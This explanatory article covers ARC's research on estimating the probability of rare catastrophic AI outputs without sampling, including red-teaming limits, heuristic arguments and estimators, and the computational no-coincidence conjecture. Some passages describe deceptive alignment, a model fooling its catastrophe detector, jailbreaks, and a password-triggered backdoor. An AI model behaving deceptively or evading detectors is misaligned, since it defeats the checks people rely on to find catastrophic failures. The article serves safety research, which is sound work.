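# Estimating the probability of catastrophic AI behavior from a network's internals, without sampling

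## Why is testing not enough to rule out rare catastrophes?

Low probability estimation is the problem of working out how likely an AI model is to produce a particular kind of output when that output is too rare to appear in any feasible number of test runs. It matters most when the output would be catastrophic, since even one occurrence may be unacceptable. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does mathematical research on AI safety, has worked since 2022 on estimating such probabilities from a model's internal structure instead of its observed behavior.

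The models in question are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers (an encoded sentence, say) into another. It has layers made up of many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own fixed multipliers, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The multipliers are the network's weights, the neuron's output is its activation for that input, and the number of neurons in a layer is the layer's width. A common choice for the simple function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 and inputs 3 and 4 computes 2·3 − 1·4 = 2 and outputs 2. With inputs 1 and 4, the sum is −2, so it outputs 0. A network made only of such layers, with every neuron connected to every neuron in the next layer,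 is a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The language models behind chatbots have other components as well, but they also use weights and activations.

Engineers start training a network with random weights. They run the network on a batch of examples, score how bad the outputs are (the score is called the loss), and shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. They repeat these steps many thousands of times. This gives them good control over how the network behaves on the kinds of examples used in training, but very little control over how it behaves on anything else. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that training may never sample a rare dangerous event, in which case the event has no effect on the finished model.

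### The quantity to estimate

ARC writes the probability of a catastrophe as

E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D.

Here x is a single input, such as a user's request together with any attached documents. D is the input distribution, which assigns a probability to every input the model might receive. M is the model, and M(x) is its output on x. C is the catastrophe detector, a program or a second model that labels an output 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. E is the expected value, which here is the average of C(M(x)) over all inputs, weighted by their probability under D. Because C returns only 0 or 1, this average is the probability that the model behaves catastrophically on an input from D. If D spread its probability evenly over ten thousand inputs, and three of them led to catastrophic outputs, E[C(M(x))] would be 0.0003.

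Many models choose their words partly at random, so the same x could lead to different outputs, which the notation doesn't seem to allow. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton solves this by counting the random draws as part of the input. The detector's 0-or-1 label can also cover events described informally. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, show how one could formalize "the model writes buggy code" by giving the output to GPT-4, asking whether the code contains bugs, and checking whether the answer ends in yes. Choosing a sensible D and building a trustworthy C are themselves hard problems, and most of ARC's mathematics takes both as given.

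### What a clean test record supports

The obvious way to estimate E[C(M(x))] is to draw inputs at random from D, run the model on each, apply the detector and average the results. This is called sampling, or the Monte Carlo method. The usual measure of its accuracy is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth. For an event of probability p, sampling with N runs has a mean squared error of p(1 − p)/N. The typical error is the square root of this, so halving it takes four times as many runs. Sampling works well for common events. If p is one half, ten thousand runs give a typical error of half a percentage point.

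Sampling estimates the probability of rare events poorly. By the same formula, using N samples to estimate a small probability p gives a squared error of roughly p/N, while always guessing zero gives p². When p is below 1/N, sampling therefore does worse than guessing zero, as Wu and colleagues observe. In practice, nearly every batch of tests contains no catastrophes, and Wu and Hilton note that the resulting estimate of zero cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

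Passing every test still lets us put an upper limit on a model's failure probability. Suppose a model passes n independent tests. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), a formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for side effects in small medical trials. When n is large, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Three hundred tests without a failure therefore give a limit of about one in a hundred, and a limit of one in a billion would take about three billion.

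Three billion runs are feasible for a tiny model. Wu and Hilton ran more than four billion per input distribution on small language models to get true values to compare their estimates with. But at a thousand tests a second, three billion tests would take five weeks for one version of one model, assuming the detector takes no more compute than the model. Tests of harmful behavior are far smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the zero-failure limit to red-teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to provoke harmful outputs. AdvBench, a public test set, has 520 prompts, and a perfect score on it supports an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate. A limit of one in a billion would take nearly six million times as many prompts.

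Kaur also calculates how much clean tests should change the beliefs of someone undecided between two hypotheses: that a model does harm once in a thousand prompts, or once in two thousand. A clean run of 520 prompts multiplies the odds on the worse hypothesis by 0.77, which lowers its probability from 50% to about 43%. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts cannot halve the odds between it and a rate half as large. Kaur does not conclude that safety tests are worthless. When the higher rate is one in a hundred, 458 clean prompts are enough to shift the same kind of odds tenfold. Ordinary testing therefore works well for common harms but provides little evidence about rare ones. The calculation also somewhat overstates the evidence from testing, because it treats the tests as independent, and ten rewordings of one prompt provide less evidence than ten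 different prompts.

All of this applies outside AI too. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces one-sided limits of this kind back to Clopper and Pearson in 1934, and cites Littlewood and Strigini (1993) for the point that demonstrating a very small failure probability takes very many trials.

A one-in-a-billion event matters partly because a deployed model may handle billions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that responds safely throughout a small beta test but reveals dangerous information once it is processing billions of requests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes low-probability events as becoming eventual certainties. If each request has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, ten billion requests will cause ten catastrophes on average, and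 the chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000.

Testing also falls short because inputs change, which Hilton considers the main reason to study such tiny probabilities. Attackers look for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safety training, and share the ones that work. An input that had a negligible probability under the testers' distribution D can be common a week after release. The probability of failure under D is then useful mainly as a sign that a failure exists and could become likely under other conditions.

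### When a search finds nothing

Testers can search for inputs that cause bad behavior instead of drawing inputs at random. Mark Xu examined how far this helps in the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), using an imaginary AI engineering assistant. The assistant M reads a project description x and suggests an action M(x). Its owners want help with all sorts of projects, but they want it never to suggest anything that leads to large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. Xu calls behavior "catastrophic" only if it must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian does not meet this definition.

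Xu assumes that the owners have a detector C with a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe, and that it is possible to build a useful assistant that never sets C off. Once the assistant is in use, however, running C on every suggestion before anyone acts on it may be impractical, because C may be a slow and careful process. In an emergency with no safe fallback, blocking the assistant's answer might also be a catastrophe. So the owners can use C in training, but after that they have to rely on the assistant.

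The standard technique for this situation is adversarial training. A red team searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, engineers train the model on those inputs until it stops misbehaving, and the red team searches again. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes this as two optimization processes running at the same time. One adjusts D to maximize E[C(M(x))], the quantity defined above, which concentrates D on inputs where the model fails, while the other adjusts the weights of M to minimize it.

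ARC considers this a good starting point with two serious weaknesses. First, a model smarter than its detector could find ways to get catastrophic outputs labeled harmless. Second, even with a perfect detector, E[C(M(x))] has to be recomputed each time D or M changes, and sampling makes this extremely slow when catastrophes are rare under D. Also, if no run in a batch triggers C, the estimate is exactly zero and stays at zero under any small change to D or the weights, so neither side of the contest has a signal for which way to adjust. The estimation methods aim to fix this second weakness.

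A red team might miss catastrophic behavior for ordinary reasons. Users will try things the team never thought of, and some will search harder than it did. Wu and Hilton add that a model trained against one search method often remains vulnerable to another. Xu describes a more worrying case, deceptive alignment, in which a malign model behaves well as long as it classifies its situation as training, so that it can do harm later. Such a model might occasionally mistake a test for deployment and misbehave, but if this happens once in a trillion tests, no red team will run enough tests to see it.

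A cleaner example comes from cryptography, where nobody has to speculate about a model's motives. A hash function such as SHA-256 scrambles any input into a string of fixed length. It is easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Suppose one particular output is catastrophic. Searching for an input that produces it is hopeless, however much computation we use. But estimating its probability is easy, because the outputs behave like random strings of 256 bits, so the answer is about 2⁻²⁵⁶, or roughly 10⁻⁷⁷. Even so, this tiny probability should not reassure us too much, since a person who chose the catastrophic output by hashing a secret password could trigger it at will.

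Kaur shows that a failed red-team campaign provides no evidence about whether a model is dangerous if the campaign is equally likely to succeed against dangerous and acceptable models. Suppose instead that it would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A single failed campaign then cuts the odds of danger by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure to do the same if the dangerous model fails on one prompt in a thousand and the acceptable one on one in two thousand. This is a good argument for using skilled attackers rather than long lists of prompts. But we cannot assume a 90% success rate when no search can reach the failure. The campaign would then find nothing, just as it would against a safe model, so its result would not be evidence of safety.

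A red team's procedure for coming up with inputs, whatever it is, defines an input distribution D. Xu suggests asking how likely that procedure was to produce a catastrophic input, whether or not it ever did. A red team that has found nothing in a million attempts might have had a one-in-a-trillion chance on each attempt, or no chance at all, and that difference could distinguish a deceptive model from a benign one.

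### Three conditions at once

ARC's simplest illustration shows how one could estimate the probability of an event that nobody has observed. Suppose that inspecting the detector C reveals that it returns 1 only when the model's output meets three separate conditions, and that each condition holds for one input in a million. Suppose also that the structure of M and D shows that the conditions are independent, meaning that whether one holds makes no difference to how often the others do. Then the probability that all three hold is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

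Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to observe all three conditions at once, or 32 years at a billion runs per second. Observing them separately would take about a million runs each, or 3 million in total. ARC adds that understanding why each condition holds as often as it does could work better still. Xu gives a more extreme example, in which the detector flags an action only if it scores too high in 20 directions at once. If a feature responsible for each direction is active on one input in a hundred, and the features are independent, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁴⁰. No feasible amount of sampling could measure a probability that small, but each of the 20 features is common enough to study quickly.

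Multiplying the three probabilities works only if the conditions are independent. If a single property of the input switched on all three of ARC's conditions, they would always occur together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the product would be too small by a factor of a trillion. Counting how often each condition holds by itself can't distinguish these cases, because the three frequencies are the same in both. The evidence has to come from the network's structure, and ARC presumes independence until it finds a reason in that structure not to. ARC acknowledges that real networks will not divide neatly into three conditions. It expects their structure to be too complicated for a person to follow, so it wants an algorithm to analyze it.

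The proposed algorithm takes the weights of M and C and a description of D, and estimates E[C(M(x))] from how the network transforms the whole distribution of inputs, without first finding a catastrophic input. Engineers could then train the model to lower that estimate, making a catastrophe less likely before anyone has seen one.

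## What is a heuristic argument?

A heuristic argument is a line of deduction that supports an estimate without proving it, so a later argument can still change the estimate. ARC makes one when it multiplies the frequencies of three conditions to get 10⁻¹⁸. Mathematicians and physicists often reason this way, but informally, using their own judgment about when it is safe. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether a computer program could do it by fixed rules.

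Their paper centers on one step, the presumption of independence. If you want the average of a product XY and know nothing about how X and Y are related, multiply their averages:

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y].

When X and Y are 0-or-1 labels for two events, this is the rule that ARC applied to its three conditions. Number theorists already used the rule, and the authors don't claim it as new. They wanted to know how a program should apply it and when to abandon it.

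### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but we can estimate how many there are below a million. The prime number theorem implies that a number near n is prime with probability about 1/ln n (ln is the natural logarithm). Near a million, that is about one number in 14. If we presume that "n is prime" and "n + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true with probability about 1/(ln n)². Summing this over all n below a million gives about 6,250 pairs. The true count is 8,169, according to *Twin Primes* on the reference site The Prime Pages, so the estimate is about 24% too low.

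The error comes from divisibility. Half of all numbers are odd, so two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time. But n + 2 is odd whenever n is, so n and n + 2 are both odd half the time, which doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 then multiplies it by 3/4. The probability that neither number is a multiple of 3 is (2/3)² = 4/9 for two unrelated numbers, but only 1/3 for n and n + 2, because n must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. For any larger prime p, the same reasoning replaces (1 − 1/p)² with 1 − 2/p, which makes less and less difference as p grows.

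| Divisibility taken into account | Estimated pairs below one million |
|---|---|
| None (presume independence) | 6,247 |
| By 2 | 12,494 |
| By 2 and 3 | 9,370 |
| By 2, 3 and 5 | 8,785 |
| By 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 8,541 |
| By every prime | 8,248 |

The final figure is within 1% of the true count. The mathematicians Hardy and Littlewood conjectured that this corrected formula stays accurate as the numbers grow. Below ten billion, its error is less than 0.005%. The conjecture is still unproven, but *Twin Prime Statistics* (Dubner, 2005) presents statistics that support it for numbers up to 10⁶⁰⁰.

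An estimate like this could be wrong by chance, or because it misses a connection that changes the whole calculation. As an example of chance, the simple rule predicts about one twin pair between 10,000 and 10,100, and there are four. As an example of a missed connection, the presumption would again give about 6,250 pairs of primes n and n + 1 below a million, and infinitely many in total. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues point out that the probabilities in a heuristic argument cover only chance. An estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ therefore doesn't account for connections that nobody has noticed.

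Some connections are much harder to spot. Consider whether two positive cubes can add up to a third, so that a³ + b³ = c³. The presumption predicts that solutions exist with probability 1, but only about three among numbers up to a million. A search up to a million finds none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The reason is an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. Careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so the lack of small solutions means there are none at all, and the estimated probability that a solution exists drops from 1 to 0.

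The presumption can also give an accurate probability for a common event while missing most of the probability of a rare one. Christiano and colleagues imagine 15 balls moving in random directions on a frictionless pool table, all starting in the left half, and ask for the probability that most of them are in the left half after 20 seconds. Treating the balls as independent lets them track the position and velocity of one typical ball instead of all 15 together, and gives an answer of almost exactly 50%. The calculation would be no harder for 10²⁰ gas molecules, which nobody could simulate.

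But if all the balls start almost straight up and down, in separate columns, they never collide and never leave the left half. The calculation misses this case because it treats every pair of balls as having a fresh chance to collide at each moment. At 20 seconds, this makes almost no difference to the 50%. After a long time, though, most of the tiny remaining excess over 50% comes from this omitted case. Such omissions are a concern for low probability estimation because the number we want to estimate is itself tiny.

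### Circuits with a shared input

Christiano and colleagues suggest logic circuits as a simple setting for studying the problem. A logic circuit takes bits, each 0 or 1, and passes them through a fixed sequence of gates. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. The task is to estimate how often the circuit outputs 1 when each input bit is set by a fair coin flip.

The simplest method works through the circuit one gate at a time, estimating the probability that each gate outputs 1 by presuming that its two inputs are independent. For an AND gate whose inputs are fair bits, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If we then learn that both inputs are copies of the same bit, the estimate rises to 1/2, because the gate outputs 1 whenever that bit is 1. Similarly, if a circuit outputs 1 exactly when k apparently unrelated fair bits are all 1, the estimate starts at 2⁻ᵏ and doubles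 if we learn that two of the bits are always equal.

Errors also build up from gate to gate. One example in the paper has three input bits and ends in an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Those inputs come from two AND gates, each with an estimated 3/8 chance of outputting 1. If the AND gates are presumed independent, the XOR gate's estimated chance of outputting 1 is 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 47%. The true chance is lower, at 25%, because the two AND gates share an input and so tend to output the same value.

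A program could avoid such errors by tracking how every group of gates varies together, but a large circuit has far too many groups. An argument can list the correlations that matter, so that the program tracks only those and presumes independence everywhere else.

### The heuristic estimator

A heuristic estimator is an efficient program G that takes a precisely defined quantity Y, such as the number of twin primes below a million, and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ written in a formal language. It returns a number, G(Y | π₁, …, πₙ), its best estimate of Y given those arguments. In the shared-bit example, Y is the probability that the AND gate outputs 1. With no arguments, G(Y) is 1/4. If π is the argument that the inputs are the same bit, G(Y | π) is 1/2.

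Christiano and colleagues modeled the heuristic estimator on a proof verifier, a program that takes a statement and a proposed proof and reports whether the proof establishes the statement, refutes it or does neither. Without a valid proof, the verifier gives no answer, whereas the estimator always returns a number, even before anyone has offered an argument. The verifier needs only one proof, because a valid proof settles the matter permanently. The estimator needs a set of arguments, because some may raise the estimate and others lower it, and the best guess should reflect both.

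It is harder to say exactly how a heuristic argument differs from a sample average. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs. The authors accept that this is more convincing evidence that the circuit nearly always outputs 1 than any heuristic argument, since no overlooked correlation could undermine it. But the test doesn't explain why the circuit behaves this way. It would give the same result if someone had made the circuit impossible to understand without changing its outputs.

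Suppose, for example, that an estimator's initial estimate is 0 for each of the 2²⁵⁶ terms in a sum. Someone then calculates a thousand terms chosen at random and finds that every one is 7. Sampling would give a total of 7 × 2²⁵⁶, on the assumption that the other terms are similar. What Christiano and colleagues call a deductive estimator would give a total of only 7,000, because the calculations directly imply nothing about the other terms. It would need an argument about those terms before changing its estimate of them.

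The authors could not turn this distinction into a definition, and their formal definition of a heuristic estimator would include a program that simply samples. Banning randomness would not exclude such programs, because a program could use a fixed rule to choose test inputs that look random. The authors still aim for deductive estimators, partly because for many circuits a short argument can estimate a probability far too small for sampling to measure.

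Neural networks are the paper's ultimate motivation, but it discusses them only briefly, in an appendix. *ARC paper* (Jenner, 2022), an outside summary, places heuristic arguments between two existing ways of analyzing networks. Interpretability research tries to make a network's workings understandable to people, and formal verification tries to prove that a program behaves as intended. A machine could check a heuristic argument, as it can a proof, but the argument would not have to be certain, and no human would have to understand it.

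### What a good estimator should do

Almost any program that returns numbers could call itself an estimator, so the paper lists six properties that a good one should have. Two of them make G behave like an average. The estimate of a constant should be that constant, and estimates should be linear: for any quantities X and Y and any numbers a and b, with the same arguments throughout,

G(aX + bY) = aG(X) + bG(Y).

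In the paper's example of what goes wrong without linearity, an estimator accepts only proofs of upper and lower limits on a quantity and returns the midpoint of the best limits so far. A and B are each 0 or 1, but their definitions are so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. Exactly one of the four possible combinations is the real one. For each combination, the best provable limits are 0 (it is not the real one) and 1 (it is), so the estimator gives it a probability of 1/2. The four probabilities then add up to 2 instead of 1, whereas a sensible estimator would give each combination 1/4.

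Another requirement is respect for proofs. If someone can prove that X is never negative, there should be an argument that keeps G(X) at least zero no matter what other arguments are added. Otherwise heuristic arguments would be weaker than the ordinary proofs they are supposed to extend. Together with linearity, this requirement also ensures that when two quantities are provably equal, some argument makes their estimates equal.

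The estimate should also stay the same when someone repeats an argument, reorders the arguments or adds an irrelevant one. Otherwise, people could change the estimate without providing new information. The last property is the presumption of independence, which means that G(XY) should equal G(X)G(Y) unless an argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related. The paper states this property and the one about irrelevant arguments only informally, because nobody has a precise definition of "irrelevant" or of "a reason to think that X and Y are related".

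Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. One difficulty is that the presumption of independence can contradict a proof. Suppose X, Y and Z are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and Y agrees with X 95% of the time and with Z 95% of the time. If we aren't told how X relates to Z and presume they are independent, we estimate that they disagree half the time. But whenever X and Z disagree, Y must disagree with one of them, and that can happen at most 10% of the time. In the paper's version, which has the same correlations, the presumption gives an average of −1.2 for (X − 2Y + Z)², although a square can't be negative.

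A good solution in this small case is to presume that X and Z are connected only through Y. They then agree 90.5% of the time, and the contradiction disappears. The authors knew no efficient way to do the same for more complicated combinations of known and unknown relationships. Their best attempt at an estimator, cumulant propagation, has all the properties except respect for proofs. ARC later developed it for neural networks. ARC's later attempts at a theory, starting with *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), add further requirements.

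### Cherry-picked arguments

No estimator can guarantee that every valid argument will bring its estimate closer to the truth, so the paper deliberately leaves this desirable property off its list. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and G starts by estimating their sum as 0. Someone proves that A = 1, so G raises its estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the valid proof has moved the estimate further from the truth.

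The twin-prime calculation has the same problem. Accounting for divisibility by 2 moves the estimate from 6,247 to 12,494, which is much further from the true count of 8,169. Someone who wanted a high count could stop there, and someone who wanted a low one could leave out 2 and account only for 3, 5, 7 and all the larger primes, which would give about 4,120. Each of these arguments is valid, and the error comes entirely from choosing which ones to include.

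For twin primes, the solution is to include all the arguments, and the later ones make little difference. Christiano and colleagues show that this doesn't always work. They consider infinite sums that have a finite total, even though the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms alone add up to minus infinity. If each argument calculates one term, someone who presents only positive terms can push the estimate as high as they like, no matter how many arguments the estimator has already received.

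Letting two people argue opposite sides can still produce a bad estimate. Suppose a list has 300 numbers, of which 100 are +2 and 200 are −1, so the true total is 0. The debaters take turns revealing one number each. One always reveals a +2 and the other a −1, so each round raises the estimate by 1. After 100 rounds the estimate is 100. The first debater then has nothing left to reveal, and the second needs another 100 turns to bring the estimate back to 0. In the paper's infinite version, the first debater never runs out and the estimate grows forever. Proving limits on the answer doesn't solve the problem either. Another of the paper's examples is a quantity that must lie between −1 and 1, but whose estimate a determined arguer could keep moving back and forth between values near −1 and values near 1.

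A person who saw only arguments for one side would ask who chose them and why. A heuristic estimator, as the paper defines it, cannot do this, because it receives no information about where the arguments came from. The authors therefore advise caution about estimates based on arguments from an untrusted source. They think the estimates are still reasonable when nobody has selected the arguments to mislead, and that the worst failures seem to affect only "poorly behaved" quantities such as these delicately balanced sums. They had no proof of this, and they say that if similar failures could occur for any quantity, the whole project would be in doubt.

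### The main open problem

The paper's main open problem is to find an estimator that accepts the arguments mathematicians find convincing without also accepting bad ones. Each test case consists of a quantity Y, an informal argument about it and the answer μ that the argument supports. An estimator passes if someone can write the informal argument as a formal one, π, such that

G(Y | π, any other arguments) ≈ μ.

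"Any other arguments" includes ones that an opponent designs to mislead. This requirement lets us test for bad arguments without first defining them, as long as we use cases where a large revision would astonish experts. For the hash function SHA-256, for example, presuming independence gives a probability of about 63% that at least one 256-bit input produces an output of all zeros. Anyone with a good reason to change that figure by even 2⁻¹²⁸ would have made a major discovery in cryptography. If an argument changes the estimate by more than that, it is almost certainly spurious.

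It is easy to design an estimator that true statements can mislead. Number theorists often predict how the primes behave by studying a random set of numbers, in which each n appears with probability 1/ln n. To improve the predictions, we might prove facts about the primes and consider only random sets that share them. Christiano and colleagues note that this would let someone reach any conclusion they liked. For example, the statement "this set matches the primes exactly up to ten million, or it has property Q" is true of the primes whatever Q is, because the first half is true. But a random set has almost no chance of matching the primes that far. Unless Q is even less likely, nearly all the random sets that satisfy the statement do so because they have property Q, so the estimator would predict that the primes have it too.

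An estimator could also cheat by storing the answers to known test cases, so the paper proposed keeping a private collection of cases for evaluation. Its authors expected to find plenty. From a random sample of the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory, they estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the problems, though they warn against taking that figure too seriously. Formalizing such arguments is much harder than finding them. Even for logic circuits, they could not write down an estimator that accepted the convincing arguments and had all six properties.

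## Is there a consistent theory of heuristic estimates?

There is no consistent theory of heuristic estimates yet. ARC has worked on finding rules that determine what a good estimator should return given certain arguments, and on finding out whether the arguments it would need always exist.

### Unpredictable errors

If you expect tomorrow's news to raise your estimate of something, you should raise the estimate today. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* applies this idea to heuristic estimators. Its authors, who include Christiano, Hilton and Eric Neyman, call it the principle of unpredictable errors. In its simplest form, it requires that for any quantity Y and argument π,

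G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) = 0.

The difference Y − G(Y | π) is the error in G's estimate of Y. Given the same argument π, G should estimate this error as zero. If it returned 3 instead, the original estimate should have been 3 higher.

The paper's running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. With no arguments, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate for all twenty is 90. Calculating that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and calculating that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate is 78, which is exact. But nothing available at the start indicated that the estimate would fall by 12, so G's initial estimate of its own final estimate should have been 90.

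The authors call the general version of this rule iterated estimation. If Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a smaller set taken from it, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

They also propose a more demanding rule, error orthogonality, under which G's errors should be unrelated to any estimate it could already have made. If G tended to guess too low whenever its estimate of some other quantity X was high, it should have used X to correct the guess. In symbols, where Π₁ and Π₂ are both taken from Π,

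G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

Both rules concern G's estimates of its own output, so they are easy to satisfy trivially. A programmer could add a special case that returns G(Y | Π′) whenever the task is to estimate G(Y | Π) from Π′. Iterated estimation would then hold no matter how G estimated everything else. The rules are also little help in designing G, because we can't use them to work out even a simple estimate without already knowing G's code.

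### Why the authors rejected "accuracy"

The authors therefore tried replacing G's estimate of its own error with the actual error, averaged over many similar problems. Suppose we have a collection of such problems, and X is a number that we can easily calculate for each one. An estimator f is accurate with respect to X if

E[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0,

where the average is over the whole collection. When X is always 1, this means that the errors average out to zero. In general, it means that adding a multiple of X to the estimate would not reduce the mean squared error.

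For example, suppose each problem is to estimate Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator f(Y) = 3c₂ ignores c₁, so its error is 2c₁. This error averages zero, so f is accurate with respect to 1. But the error times c₁ averages 2, so f is not accurate with respect to c₁, and adding 2c₁ to f would improve it.

Accuracy seemed to offer a way to merge arguments. Each argument would give its own estimate, and the merged estimate would be a weighted sum of these, with weights fitted by linear regression. It would automatically be accurate with respect to each of the original estimates.

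The paper tests this on the permanent of a square table of numbers. To calculate a permanent, you choose one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products for every possible choice. A 3×3 table has only six choices, but a 30×30 table has about 10³², and nobody knows an efficient way to get the exact answer for large tables in general. The presumption of independence gives three quick estimates, which for a 3×3 table are:

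- **Rows:** multiply the three row totals, then multiply by 6/27, because only 6 of the 27 ways to take one entry from each row use every column.
- **Columns:** do the same with the column totals.
- **Whole table:** cube the total of all nine entries, then multiply by 6/729.

A table with 10 in one corner and zeros everywhere else has a permanent of 0, because every product includes a zero. The row and column estimates are both 0, and the whole-table estimate is about 8.2. When fitted to tables of random normal numbers, the regression gives the row and column estimates weights of about 0.87 each and the whole-table estimate a weight of about −0.30. The merged estimate is therefore about −2.5, although a table with no negative entries can't have a negative permanent.

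A more sensible way to merge the three estimates is to start with the whole-table estimate, multiply it by a correction for using each row once (the row estimate divided by the whole-table estimate), and then multiply by a similar correction for columns. This gives row estimate × column estimate ÷ whole-table estimate, which here is 0 × 0 ÷ 8.2 = 0. The merged estimate is never negative for a table without negative entries. Yet it fails the accuracy test, and the authors know of no natural collection of tables on which its errors average out to zero. The accuracy test concerns what we can add to an estimate, whereas the natural corrections here multiply it.

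They found two more difficulties. In another test case, the average product of many correlated normal variables, finding the exact regression weights for just two estimates is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an arbitrary logic puzzle. An approximate version is feasible when the estimates don't overlap too much. Someone also has to choose the collection of problems, and the choice seems arbitrary. The goal is the best estimate of one particular quantity given certain arguments, and that shouldn't depend on which other quantities are in the collection.

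For these reasons, they concluded that accuracy could not replace the two original rules. They still think a good estimator should satisfy some version of the principle of unpredictable errors, but they have no version they are happy with. Two of the earlier requirements, linearity and respect for proofs, are not enough by themselves. Neyman had already found an algorithm that satisfies both for logic circuits, but its estimates change when it is given an uninformative argument. The researchers hope that one further property would determine the right estimator, if there is one. ARC's later work uses a more practical standard, comparing estimators with sampling.

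### Does every surprising fact have a reason?

Even a perfect estimator would be useless without good arguments to give it. ARC bases its confidence that such arguments exist on a principle proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, each digit seems to make up 10% of the decimal expansion of π, though nobody has proved this. If 3 turned out to make up 11% in the long run, Gowers would expect an explanation.

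The explanation doesn't have to be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. This pattern is called Chebyshev's bias. Mathematicians have a heuristic explanation for it, but they can prove that the bias exists only by assuming unproven strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Neyman treats a trained neural network as a coincidence of this kind. The network's loss on the training data is far lower than a random network's, so ARC believes that something in its structure must explain the difference. Other researchers disagreed, and the argument was hard to settle while the principle was informal, so Neyman presents a precise version that ARC formulated in 2023.

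It concerns reversible circuits, which are logic circuits whose gates never lose information, so that every possible output comes from exactly one input. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a verifier V, an algorithm that takes a circuit C and a string π and runs in polynomial time (no longer than some fixed power of the size of what it reads), such that:

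- for every C that has property P, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C for which V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no π for which V(C, π) = 1.

To see why property P would be an outrageous coincidence, take n = 20. About a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each of these has about a one-in-a-million chance of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so we would expect about a million of them to do so. The chance that none do is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰. Some circuits have property P for obvious reasons. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has it for some reason, and that a fast program can detect that reason with the help of a short string.

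V must accept every circuit with property P when given the right string, but it may also accept some circuits without P. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the rest. We would expect one case of zeros leading to zeros on average, so the chance of none is about 37%. V must accept the circuits of this type that have P by luck. The only reason anyone can give for accepting them is that they leave the first n bits alone, which is also true of the 63% without P, so V will accept those too. This is fine as long as such circuits make up less than 1% of random circuits.

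Without the 1% allowance, V would have to reject every circuit that lacks property P, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists and ARC believe is false. With the allowance, V only has to detect structure that could produce property P. Glauber De Bona showed in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) that, under an extra assumption, a weak version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones.

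ARC first tried a simpler property, that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. But a verifier could check this well enough without any explanation, by running the circuit on a few random inputs. This doesn't work for property P when n is large, because a violation may be too rare for sampling to find.

### What a refutation would mean

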